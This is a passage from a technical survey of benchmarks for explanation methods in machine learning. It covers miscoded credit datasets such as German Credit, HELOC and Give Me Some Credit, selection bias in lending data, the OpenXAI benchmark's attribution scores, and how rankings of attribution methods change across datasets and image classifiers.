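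The labelling mistakes have also spread into generated text. For *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) had six language models each write five loan application letters for each of the 1,000 borrowers, to study what a form leaves out about a person. They cite Grömping's report, but they chose the dataset partly for its "clear encoding" and used the 1994 labels in their worked example. Here is the profile from that example, with the 1994 labels beside the corrected ones.

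| Column | Profile in the example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | Overdrawn | None |
| Credit history | Critical account or other credits | All credits at this bank repaid on time |
| Purpose | Furniture or equipment | Used car |
| Sex and marital status | Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man |
| Property | Building society savings or life insurance | Car or other property |
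| Housing | Rented | Free of charge |
| Foreign worker | Yes | No |

In the letter, written by OpenAI's model o3, the applicant asks for 1,049 marks for office equipment and explains that their account is overdrawn by 175 marks after they paid for a language course. The actual borrower wanted a used car and had no checking account. This does limited harm to the paper's own purpose because Elstner and Potthast measure the gap between each letter and the profile it came from, which is the same size whether or not the profile is true. It would matter a lot to anyone who used the 30,000 letters to learn how real applicants describe themselves.

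Some copies of the data are harder to repair than the original 1994 file, which users can fix by swapping in a new code table. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, replaced the codes in its version with words, so A11 became "<0" and A14 became "no checking". Users of this copy see only the words and have no particular reason to doubt them.

### The corrected release

The UCI Machine Learning Repository has hosted corrected data for the same 1,000 loans since November 2019 as *South German Credit*, with a new code table and a loading script. An update followed in 2020. The 1994 release is still in the repository with its old code table, so a newcomer searching for German Credit can easily download the wrong version.

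Even the corrected version contains loan amounts that were transformed before publication, and neither the original amounts nor the formula survives. The transformation preserved the order of the loans, which is enough for a decision tree that splits only on whether an amount is above some cut-off. For a linear model, though, a statement such as "another 1,000 marks raises the risk by two points" has no definite meaning, because a step of 1,000 in the file may stand for different sums at different places on the scale. The R package liver includes the corrected data, but its help page, *South German Credit Data*, describes the column as the credit amount in Deutsche Mark without mentioning the transformation.

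### HELOC, Give Me Some Credit and Adult

FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, released the HELOC data for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. A HELOC, or home equity line of credit, lets homeowners borrow against the value of their house. The file describes 10,459 anonymised applicants with 23 features from credit bureau records. About 52% of the applicants are labelled "Bad", meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

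The HELOC file uses negative numbers as codes for missing values: −9 means that there is no bureau record, −8 that the record has no usable entries and −7 that the question does not apply. For 588 applicants, every feature is −9. The −7 code is the most misleading because it often marks a favorable record. In the column for months since the last missed payment, a person who missed one this month has a 0, and a person who has never missed one has a −7. A linear model that treats these codes as ordinary numbers will rate never having missed a payment as slightly worse than having missed one this month, and a faithful attribution will then show the clean record counting against the applicant.

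The anonymised HELOC file has no age, sex, place or date, so nobody can use it to test whether an explanation holds for another state or year. One of its strongest features is an external risk estimate that summarises other risk markers. An explanation that ranks this estimate first doesn't show how another model produced it.

Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 competition on Kaggle. Its main file has 150,000 borrowers and ten features, and the label marks those who fell at least 90 days behind within two years, about 6.7%. It has no comparable list of special codes, but it plainly contains some. Three columns count late payments, each for a different length of delay, and in 269 rows all three contain 96 or 98. Nobody can be one to two months late 98 times in two years, so these values must be codes.

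Those 269 rows are under 0.2% of the file, yet they make the three columns almost perfectly correlated. Without them the correlation is weak. When the rows are included, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation spreads the attribution among the columns, as in the earlier example of two correlated features, while a version that ignores correlation does not. Two analysts could therefore get different feature rankings if only one of them had cleaned the data. The file also contains outliers, including a borrower aged 0 and a value above 50,000 for the share of available credit in use, which should rarely exceed 1. For borrowers with no recorded income, the debt-to-income ratio seems to contain the debt itself.

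Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the March 1994 Current Population Survey and donated it to the UCI archive in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Adult contains no loans, but studies often use this task as a stand-in for predicting creditworthiness, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* lists the dataset under finance. Lenders ask applicants to report their income, whereas a credit model has to predict repayment, so an attribution for education on Adult is little evidence of how education would affect a credit score.

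Adult's known defects are milder than those of German Credit. Fabris and colleagues note that about 7% of the rows have missing values, that people tend to under-report their income in surveys, and that the compilers capped capital gains at $99,999 to keep the richest respondents anonymous. They add that the meaning of one variable, "fnlwgt", is unclear.

The income threshold is a more serious problem. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the data from the original survey so that they could vary the threshold, and found that both accuracy and measures of fairness depended heavily on it. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes, but at about the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that always predicts a low income is therefore right about most people in those groups. The threshold also matters for explanations, because so few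 women earned above $50,000 that a model may learn to rely on sex more than it would with a threshold of $25,000.

As a replacement for Adult, Ding and colleagues built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. The income task alone has more than 1.6 million people in its 2018 edition. Other tasks concern employment, health insurance, moving house and travel to work, but none of the tasks concerns credit. Users can choose the income threshold, the year and the state, so they can train a model on data from California and explain it on data from Mississippi, with the same questions and codes in both. This is the most useful property for research on transfer, and the original Adult lacks it.

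### Applicants who never got a loan

German Credit, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit show repayment only for people who got credit, but a lender also needs information about people who didn't. German Credit contains applicants whom a bank clerk had already judged creditworthy. Courts create a similar gap in bail data when they detain defendants, but a lender's selection is more closely tied to the prediction, because the lender refuses people for looking risky.

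This selection can reverse an explanation. Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 with a job and 100 without. Of those with a job, 20% would fail to repay. Of those without a job, 20 have wealthy parents who would help out, and 10% of these would fail to repay. Half of the other 80 would fail, so the failure rate for all 100 people without a job is 42%. A clerk who knows the families lends to everyone with a job and to the 20 with wealthy parents, but the file doesn't mention the parents. Among the loans in the file, the failure rate is therefore 20% for people with a job and 10% for people without one.

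| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with a job | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate without a job | 42% | 10% |
| Average failure rate | 31% | 18.3% |
| SHAP score for having no job | +11 points | −8.3 points |

A model trained on the accepted applicants learns that being out of work is a good sign. The SHAP score of −8.3 for being out of work is faithful to the model, and any removal test on the same data would confirm it. If the bank then replaces the clerk with the model, the model will rate all 100 people without a job as excellent customers.

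Fabris and colleagues add that the selection matters less if a clerk continues to screen applicants first and the model decides only among those who pass, because the people in the dataset then resemble the applicants the model will assess. Otherwise the lender has to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, which credit analysts call reject inference, or lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses. Häußler did not consider lending without screening a viable way to get a representative sample.

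### Newer and larger datasets

The easiest improvement to find is a larger dataset. A 2005 dataset of Taiwanese credit card clients covers 30,000 people, and the Home Credit data, from a 2018 Kaggle competition, cover about 307,500 loan applications. But the Home Credit data have familiar defects. Three of the most predictive features are scores from unnamed external sources, so, as with HELOC's risk estimate, an explanation that points to one of them can't show what the score was based on. Applicants without a job are often recorded as having been employed for 365,243 days, about a thousand years. Missing values are so common that when Gupta and colleagues dropped every row with a gap in their chosen features, only 98,859 applicants remained. These applicants may differ from the ones dropped, since people with little credit history are more likely to lack an external score.

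A second Home Credit competition, in 2024, provided about 1.5 million cases spread over many weeks and rewarded models whose performance held up over time. Its data are better suited than the older files to studying whether explanations drift, but they still include outcomes only for people who received loans.

US mortgage records fill part of this gap. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report their applications, and Fabris and colleagues put the total at roughly 200 million records. Since 2018 the reports have included more detail on the applicant, the house and the loan terms, and applicants state their own race, ethnicity and sex. The records include refused applicants, usually with the lender's stated reasons, which researchers can compare with a model's explanations. They do not show whether borrowers later repaid. A model trained on them therefore predicts the lender's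 decision, much as some models trained on COMPAS data predict the COMPAS score, and its explanations describe lending habits rather than risk.

Another remedy is to use many datasets instead of relying on one. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets with standard code for loading and cleaning them. About 13% come from finance. The datasets vary widely in size, from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million, but nearly 60% come from the United States.

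Simson and colleagues then used it to compare seven methods for making models fairer. They paired each dataset with different sensitive attributes, such as sex or age, to create 136 scenarios, and trained 5,440 models. Some methods tended to do well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios and none was consistently the best. How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute was among the most important influences on the results. Testing only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit would have hidden most of the variation in ranks. The study covered debiasing methods, so its findings may not apply to explanation methods.

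## Tabular data: the OpenXAI benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues used the OpenXAI library to run the same six attribution methods on eight tabular datasets, so anyone can check whether a ranking from one dataset holds on the others. This is the closest equivalent for explanation methods to the work of Simson and colleagues, who showed how much the rankings of fairness methods vary between datasets.

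### Methods, datasets and measures

The six methods are the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and two variations on the gradient, called gradient × input and SmoothGrad. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, so a feature with the value zero always scores zero. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The benchmark also includes a random baseline.

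Five of the seven real datasets are German Credit, HELOC, Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 applicants, which equals the full file minus the 588 applicants with only −9 codes. The other two real datasets are medical and come from Pima Indians Diabetes (768 people, 8 features) and the Framingham Heart Study (3,658 people, 15 features). The eighth dataset is synthetic and has 5,000 points with 20 independent features. For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They explained predictions for up to 1,000 test rows per dataset.

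Six of OpenXAI's eleven measures compare an explanation with a reference answer. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. The other four compare signs or the order of the whole list. Krishna and colleagues introduced these six measures to compare explanation methods with one another. Agarwal and colleagues apply them to the logistic regressions, using each model's coefficients as the reference answer.

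Two further measures are mild forms of the removal test and work on any model. The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, adds a little noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the predicted probability moves. A larger gap is better. PGU does the same with the unimportant features, where a smaller gap is better. The last three measures concern stability. Agarwal and colleagues also compare average scores between groups, such as men and women, to see whether one group gets worse explanations.

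### Perfect scores on the linear models

The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients score 1.00, to two decimal places, on all six agreement measures for the logistic regressions on every dataset. The lowest single score is 0.998, on Adult. Apart from LIME, the other methods do much worse.

| Dataset | Random, feature agreement | SHAP, feature agreement | Gradient × input, feature agreement | LIME, feature agreement | LIME, rank agreement |
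|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.155 | 0.544 | 0.555 | 0.822 | 0.433 |
| German Credit | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.837 |
| HELOC | 0.149 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Adult | 0.188 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.924 | 0.875 |
| COMPAS | 0.209 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.197 | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Pima | 0.154 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
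| Framingham | 0.168 | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.971 | 0.951 |

The random column gives the chance baseline. Two random lists of the top k features out of d have an expected overlap of k/d. Agarwal and colleagues write that they average over every possible k, which would put this baseline at about one half. The published figures instead fit an average over the top quarter of the features. On HELOC, averaging over k from 1 to 6 out of 23 features gives 3.5/23 = 0.152, and the random column has 0.149. SHAP's 0.195 on HELOC is therefore a poor result for the top-ranked features, and on Give Me Some Credit SHAP does worse than chance.

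None of this shows that gradients are good explanations or that SHAP is a bad one. A logistic regression predicts the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where w is the vector of coefficients. Its gradient for feature i is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as their coefficients and gives them the same signs. The coefficients are also the reference answer, so the gradient is always correct by that standard. SmoothGrad averages p(1 − p) over noisy copies of the input, so its result is also a multiple of w.

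Integrated gradients gets its perfect score because Agarwal and colleagues switched off the method's final multiplication. As Sundararajan and colleagues define it, the method averages the gradients along a path and then multiplies the average for each feature by that feature's distance from its baseline. Without the multiplication, the method returns a multiple of w for a logistic regression. With the multiplication and a baseline of zero, it would rank the features exactly as gradient × input does, and its feature agreement on HELOC would be 0.205 instead of 1.00.

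The perfect scores therefore transfer to any dataset, including one filled with random numbers, so eight datasets provide no better evidence for them than one.

SHAP can score poorly against a model's coefficients even when it is computed correctly. In the earlier example with f = 2x₁ + x₂, SHAP correctly ranked x₂ first on the dataset where x₁ was close to its mean. The coefficients rank x₁ first, so SHAP's rank agreement there would be zero. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, object to such comparisons. They argue that gradients are the wrong reference for SHAP and similar methods, because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while these methods divide the output among the features.

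In OpenXAI, SHAP's scores stay very close to those of gradient × input on all eight datasets, as one would expect if SHAP compared each feature with zero rather than with its mean. Comparing with zero would hurt SHAP most on datasets with many zero values. German Credit has 60 columns once its categories are converted into yes/no columns, and at most 20 of them can be nonzero for any borrower. Both methods would then give at least 40 columns a score of zero, however large their coefficients. Those zeros are sensible if the scores are meant to show what contributed to the model's output for this borrower, but not if they are meant to show which features the output is sensitive to.

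Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, that a method scores best if it ranks the features identically for every applicant, because the coefficients are the same for every row. But people use local explanations because applicants differ. The comparison also ignores real differences between models. A model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same ideal ranking as one with 0.5 and 0.3, although the second feature matters relatively more in the second model.

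LIME is the only high-scoring method whose result the algebra doesn't guarantee, because it estimates the coefficients from samples. It usually finds the right top features but often gets their order wrong. Its rank agreement is 0.433 on the synthetic data, 0.682 on HELOC, 0.985 on Pima and 0.997 on COMPAS. If it had been tested only on COMPAS, it would have looked almost as good as the gradient.

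### Faithfulness on the neural networks

A neural network has no single coefficient vector to use as the reference, so only PGI and PGU apply. The table below gives the PGI figures. SmoothGrad is omitted because its figures are almost identical to the gradient's.

| Dataset | Random | SHAP | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.117 |
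| German Credit | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| HELOC | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Adult | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Pima | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Framingham | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.088 |

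The broad order carries over quite well. On seven of the eight datasets, the gradient and LIME beat SHAP and gradient × input. German Credit reverses this, but SHAP's lead over the gradient there is only 0.007, and each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.004, so the reversal may be chance. (Both methods explain the same borrowers, so a row-by-row comparison would settle it better than the published averages can.)

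The finer ranking of methods does not transfer across datasets. Integrated gradients is narrowly first on Adult but falls behind gradient × input on the synthetic data. The gaps between scores vary even more. SHAP does no better than random scores on Adult, but does twice as well as random on COMPAS.

The broad order is also partly built into the measure. If the noise is small, the output changes by about the sum of each noise value times the gradient. For noise with standard deviation s, the average size of the change is then roughly

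PGI ≈ 0.8 × s × √(sum of the squared gradients of the chosen features)

With s = 0.1 and f = 2x₁ + x₂, noise in x₁ changes the output by 0.16 on average and noise in x₂ by 0.08. An explanation scores highest if it picks the features with the largest gradients, so another method can outscore the gradient only where the network is nonlinear within the range of the noise. Agarwal and colleagues also ran LIME and SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same as in the PGI test, so these methods describe the model in the same neighbourhood as the test. Rawal and colleagues point out that SHAP or LIME can come out ahead on PGI if the noise is chosen to suit them.

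If the German Credit reversal is real, the yes/no columns may explain it. OpenXAI flips the values in these columns about 8% of the time instead of changing them slightly. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which never happens in a yes/no column, whereas SHAP with a baseline of zero compares a "yes" with a "no".

### Stability

Whether integrated gradients remains the most stable method across datasets depends on the stability measure. Each measure divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in another quantity, such as the model's output, and takes the worst case among slightly altered copies of the input. Agarwal and colleagues report the results on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Relative to changes in the output, integrated gradients is the most stable method on all eight logistic regressions, but on only four of the eight neural networks.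 On the other four networks, the gradient is more stable for German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and Framingham, and gradient × input is more stable for the synthetic data. Relative to changes in the network's first layer, integrated gradients is the most stable method on all eight networks.

LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad mostly score close to the random baseline. The cause is probably random sampling and has little to do with the models. On a logistic regression, SmoothGrad should be about as smooth as the plain gradient, but on German Credit it scores 8.87 relative to changes in the input, against −0.01 for the gradient. The test changes the input by around 0.00001, and if SmoothGrad draws different noise for each changed copy of the input, its average shifts by far more than that. Drawing more samples could reduce the problem.

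On some of the neural networks, SmoothGrad is less stable than random scores (31.3 against 11.6 on the synthetic data). The stability ranking of the three sampling methods also changes between datasets, with LIME the most stable on Adult and the least stable on Framingham.

### How good the models are

On German Credit, the logistic regression classifies 64.0% of the test loans correctly and the neural network 61.5%, while calling every loan good would score 70%. The models are better than this comparison suggests, because Agarwal and colleagues weighted the classes during training so that the rarer bad loans count for more. A model that catches 60% of the bad loans and approves 66% of the good ones is right 64% of the time, but it is more useful to a lender than one that approves every loan.

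Still, the German Credit models are weak. A 20% test split contains only 200 loans, so an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of more than three points. Agarwal and colleagues also chose the training epoch with the best test accuracy, so even these figures may be slightly too high. Krishna and colleagues got accuracies between 69% and 75% on the same dataset with four kinds of model.

The other credit and income models vary in how much they improve on always predicting the most common class. On HELOC, where about 52% of applicants are "Bad", the two models reach 72% and 74% accuracy. On Adult, they reach 83% and 85%, compared with about 76% for always predicting a low income. On Give Me Some Credit, both are within a percentage point of the 93% achieved by always predicting no financial trouble.

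The study by Krishna and colleagues also gives evidence about which label OpenXAI's COMPAS models predict. Their own models predict the COMPAS risk group, with two-year rearrest as one of seven input features, and reach 82% to 84%, close to OpenXAI's 85%. Their file has 4,937 defendants, which is four fifths of OpenXAI's 6,172, rounded down. It looks like the training part of the same file, and Satyapriya Krishna and Himabindu Lakkaraju worked on both papers. OpenXAI's COMPAS models therefore very probably imitate Northpointe's score, although neither paper confirms that the labels match.

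### Whether flawed data spoil the test

A faithfulness test measures what the model used, so there is a good case that bad data do no harm. Neither the agreement measures nor PGI uses the true outcomes or the column names, so the wrong code table doesn't affect the scores. If someone shuffled all the repayment labels in German Credit and retrained the models, the predictions would be worthless, but an explanation could still correctly describe how the model arrived at them.

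But the model being explained depends on its training data. If the labels contain little signal, the model may respond only weakly to its inputs, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. On the German Credit logistic regression, all six methods have a PGI of 0.026, although their feature agreement ranges from 0.17 to 1.00. On Adult, PGI clearly separates the gradient (0.124) from SHAP (0.062). The identical scores on German Credit may be due to weak labels, the dataset's large number of columns, or both.

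Errors in the feature values can do more damage than errors in the labels. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1. In Give Me Some Credit, the columns for late payments contain the codes 96 and 98. If rows with these codes remain in the trimmed file of 102,209 borrowers, noise of 0.1 on the new scale corresponds to almost ten late payments, more than most borrowers will ever have. PGI would then measure how the model responds to unrealistic inputs, and removing a few hundred of these rows could change the scores of every method.

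Correlated features cause a similar problem even in clean data. Adding noise to one column at a time can produce combinations that never occur, such as a borrower who both rents and owns the same home.

The group comparisons depend on the columns being correct. Agarwal and colleagues find the largest gaps between men and women for SHAP and gradient × input on Adult. They also compare the sexes on German Credit, but they use the UCI release from before the correction, in which the sex of 310 borrowers can't be determined. Their figures for that dataset therefore can't show whether women get worse explanations.

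On balance, the faithfulness scores remain valid for the sixteen models in the benchmark even if labels are wrong, but bad feature values may distort them. Applying the scores to a real lender requires evidence that the lender's model and applicants resemble those in the benchmark. A German Credit model that is 64% accurate poorly represents one that a bank would use.

### Why the methods disagree

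Before OpenXAI, Krishna and colleagues had compared the same six methods with one another on COMPAS and German Credit. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because that dataset has more features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

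On both datasets, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In OpenXAI, integrated gradients agrees with the gradient instead. Krishna and colleagues most likely left integrated gradients' multiplication by the input turned on. The name "integrated gradients" refers to what are in effect different methods in the two papers.

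Rawal and colleagues give an example from the Pima data, where a neural network predicts that a woman has diabetes. The gradient ranks the diabetes pedigree function, a score for family history, as the most important feature. SHAP ranks glucose first and treats her body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and integrated gradients also give glucose high importance, but treat her body mass index as evidence for diabetes. A doctor would have reason to worry about the disagreement over body mass index, since it concerns the direction of an effect and not just its size.

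Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement, but think most of it comes from different baselines rather than differences in quality. Suppose a feature adds its own value to the output and averages 2 across the dataset. For a person with the value 2, three methods give different scores that are all right about the model. Gradient × input gives 2 because it compares the value with zero, SHAP gives 0 because it compares the value with the average, and the gradient gives 1 whatever the value.

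To test this, Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect on every case. SHAP-type methods, and integrated gradients with the mean as baseline, tracked those effects closely. The gradient did not, because its score for a linear effect hardly changes from case to case. But when the task was to identify which 10 of 20 features mattered at all, the gradient was almost perfect for linear effects. The method that ranks first in OpenXAI can thus rank last in one reasonable benchmark and first in another. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so the results do not show that baselines explain all the disagreement on real data.

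Feature scaling also matters. Koenen and Wright found that methods with a baseline of zero work best when each feature's average is zero. After OpenXAI's rescaling, zero is the lowest value in the dataset, which puts those methods at a disadvantage.

Practitioners' preferences tend to differ from OpenXAI's scores. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7.0%, although OpenXAI scores the two about equally. Some based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, others on intuition, and 23% of responses said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. Of 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them.

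### The same decision from different kinds of model

OpenXAI covers only logistic regressions and neural networks. Many people use models built from decision trees for tabular data. The gradient-based methods that rank highest in the benchmark can't explain these models, because they have no useful gradients. SHAP and LIME can, but their explanations depend on the kind of model, even when two models make identical decisions.

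Suppose two models decide loan applications using two independent yes/no features: low income, which applies to 20% of applicants, and high debt, which applies to 50%. The first model is a decision tree that outputs 1 (refuse) if both features apply and 0 (accept) otherwise. The second is a linear model that adds 0.5 for each feature that applies, and a total above 0.75 means refusal. The two models make the same decision about every possible applicant. For example, both accept an applicant who has a low income but not high debt.

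| Model | Average output | SHAP score for low income | SHAP score for no high debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.35 | +0.40 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Decision tree | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |

The two explanations differ, but each is faithful to its own model. Low income is the most important feature for the linear model, while the absence of high debt is the most important for the tree, which refuses only applicants with high debt.

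Thackshanaramana measured how common this is on 24 datasets from 16 fields, using logistic regression and four kinds of tree-based model. The study compared the models' SHAP explanations only on test cases where all five models gave the same label, which were about 68% of test cases on average. It calculated a rank correlation for each of 93,510 pairs of explanations, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets.

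The direction of this result holds well across datasets, but the amount of disagreement varies. On a banknote dataset with 4 features, 12.3% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 61.4% on a text dataset with 856 features. On Adult, Thackshanaramana looked at 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The two models' top three features differed in at least one place for 99.5% of them. The top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would notice something only in the logistic regression explanation.

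The evidence doesn't fully support Thackshanaramana's conclusion that the kind of model determines the explanation. The study computed SHAP with one algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. When the study used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike, and that may well be part of the reason.

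Another experiment trained both models in each pair on the same data, to rule out differences in the data. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. The two XGBoost models probably matched only because the seed has no effect with default settings, which makes them the same model. The earlier figure of 0.676 is a better guide to how much two different tree-based models would agree.

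Neural networks fit the pattern least well. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly higher than the 0.509 for a neural network paired with a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana suspects that training runs from different starting points reach different solutions with similar predictions, but did not test this. If that is right, a bank that retrains its network on the same data could give the same applicant the same decision for different reasons.

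## Image classifiers: rankings of methods on different datasets

Image classifiers have far more input features than the models in OpenXAI. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while the German Credit dataset has 60 columns. Researchers mostly judge explanations of image classifiers with removal tests, as with OpenXAI's neural networks.

### Eight datasets from MNIST to ImageNet

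In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on eight datasets. They give the number of methods as 14 but list 17, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and several methods related to SHAP. On each dataset, they explained 256 images that the network had classified correctly.

| Datasets | Image size | Network |
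|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28, grey | Two convolutional layers |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet and Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet-18 |

Most of the 14 measures used were removal tests. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, up to 15% of the image, and averages the model's output along the way, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels. Another measure, impact coverage, pastes in a patch designed to fool the network and checks whether the explanation highlights it.

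For each method and measure, Gevaert and colleagues use a paired t-test to compare the method's score on each image with the score of a random map on the same image. If the difference is significant (p < 0.01 after correcting for the number of methods), they report an effect size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For example, a method that beats the random map by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an effect size of 0.5. They then rescale the effect sizes so that the best method on each measure gets a 1. The published values therefore show how methods compare with one another, but not how good the best one is.

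On MNIST, most methods beat the random baseline on nearly every measure. On FashionMNIST, a sizeable group of methods, including SmoothGrad and the Grad-CAM family, does clearly worse than the rest. On the CIFAR datasets and the large photographs, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME do better on some measures, and fine-grained ones such as DeepLIFT do better on others. Grad-CAM is coarse because it makes its heat map from the activations in a late layer, where a large photograph has shrunk to a grid of about 7 by 7.

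Even a basic sanity check can give different results on different datasets. The check replaces the network's weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation, which should change substantially. Gevaert and colleagues count a method as failing if the original and new explanations have a rank correlation above 0.2. The gradient and integrated gradients pass on every dataset. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, passes on MNIST, the only dataset on which its inventors had run the check, but fails on other datasets.

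### DeepSHAP against DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains a prediction by comparing the network's activations on the image with those on a reference image. DeepSHAP repeats this for several reference images and averages the results to approximate SHAP values, so it takes much more computation. Gevaert and colleagues calculated the share of images on which DeepSHAP scores better than DeepLIFT to find out whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

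This share can differ a lot from the average score. Suppose DeepSHAP is better by 0.01 on seven images and worse by 0.02 on three. It is better on 70% of the images, but its average lead is only 0.001. The share is more useful to someone who needs a good explanation for each image.

On ImageNet, DeepSHAP does better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most measures. The two methods are much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT does better on a majority of images for almost every measure. The ImageNet result is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 256 images a share near one half has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A developer who tested only on MNIST or only on ImageNet would therefore pick the worse method for the other dataset, and using DeepSHAP on MNIST would also take more computation.

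### Agreement between images and between measures

A measure might also rank the methods differently from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues quantify this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether several raters agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures how well the rankings of the methods agree across images, treating each image as a rater. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random.

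If one of two methods wins on 80% of images, their ranking differs between two randomly chosen images with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. By chance it would differ half the time, so α = 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. A win rate of 60% gives an α of only 0.04. Two methods can therefore have a real difference across the dataset even when α is low, but detecting that difference takes many images.

Most measures have a low alpha, and the two exceptions are of limited use, since one measures stability rather than faithfulness and the other, impact coverage, works only on the large photographs. The measures are generally most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but insertion is inconsistent on almost every dataset, and no group of measures is the most consistent on all of them. Alpha can't show whether rankings transfer, because Gevaert and colleagues calculate it within one dataset at a time. A measure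 could have an alpha of 1 on both MNIST and ImageNet and still rank the methods in opposite orders.

Most pairs of measures also correlate weakly, so a method that does well on one may do poorly on another. Gevaert and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures capture different properties, even though most of them are meant to measure faithfulness.

### The network changes along with the pictures

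Gevaert and colleagues used a different network for each image size, so the reversal between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT could come from the images, their size or the network. They also describe a dependence on "the dataset and/or the model".

Some of Gevaert and colleagues' other comparisons avoid this problem. MNIST and FashionMNIST have the same image size and network design, so the poor results of several methods on FashionMNIST are probably due to the images. Results differ less among ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, which also share an image size and network design. Results also differ little across four tabular datasets, including Adult, for which they trained networks of a single design, except on two measures that count how many features it takes to change the predicted class. Part of the variation across the eight image datasets may therefore be due to the networks.

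Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran the opposite experiment. They kept the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and changed the network, applying 13 methods to eight architectures. They ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The rankings on two architectures had an average rank correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM hit the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than the 61% for a random pixel. (The boxes are large.)

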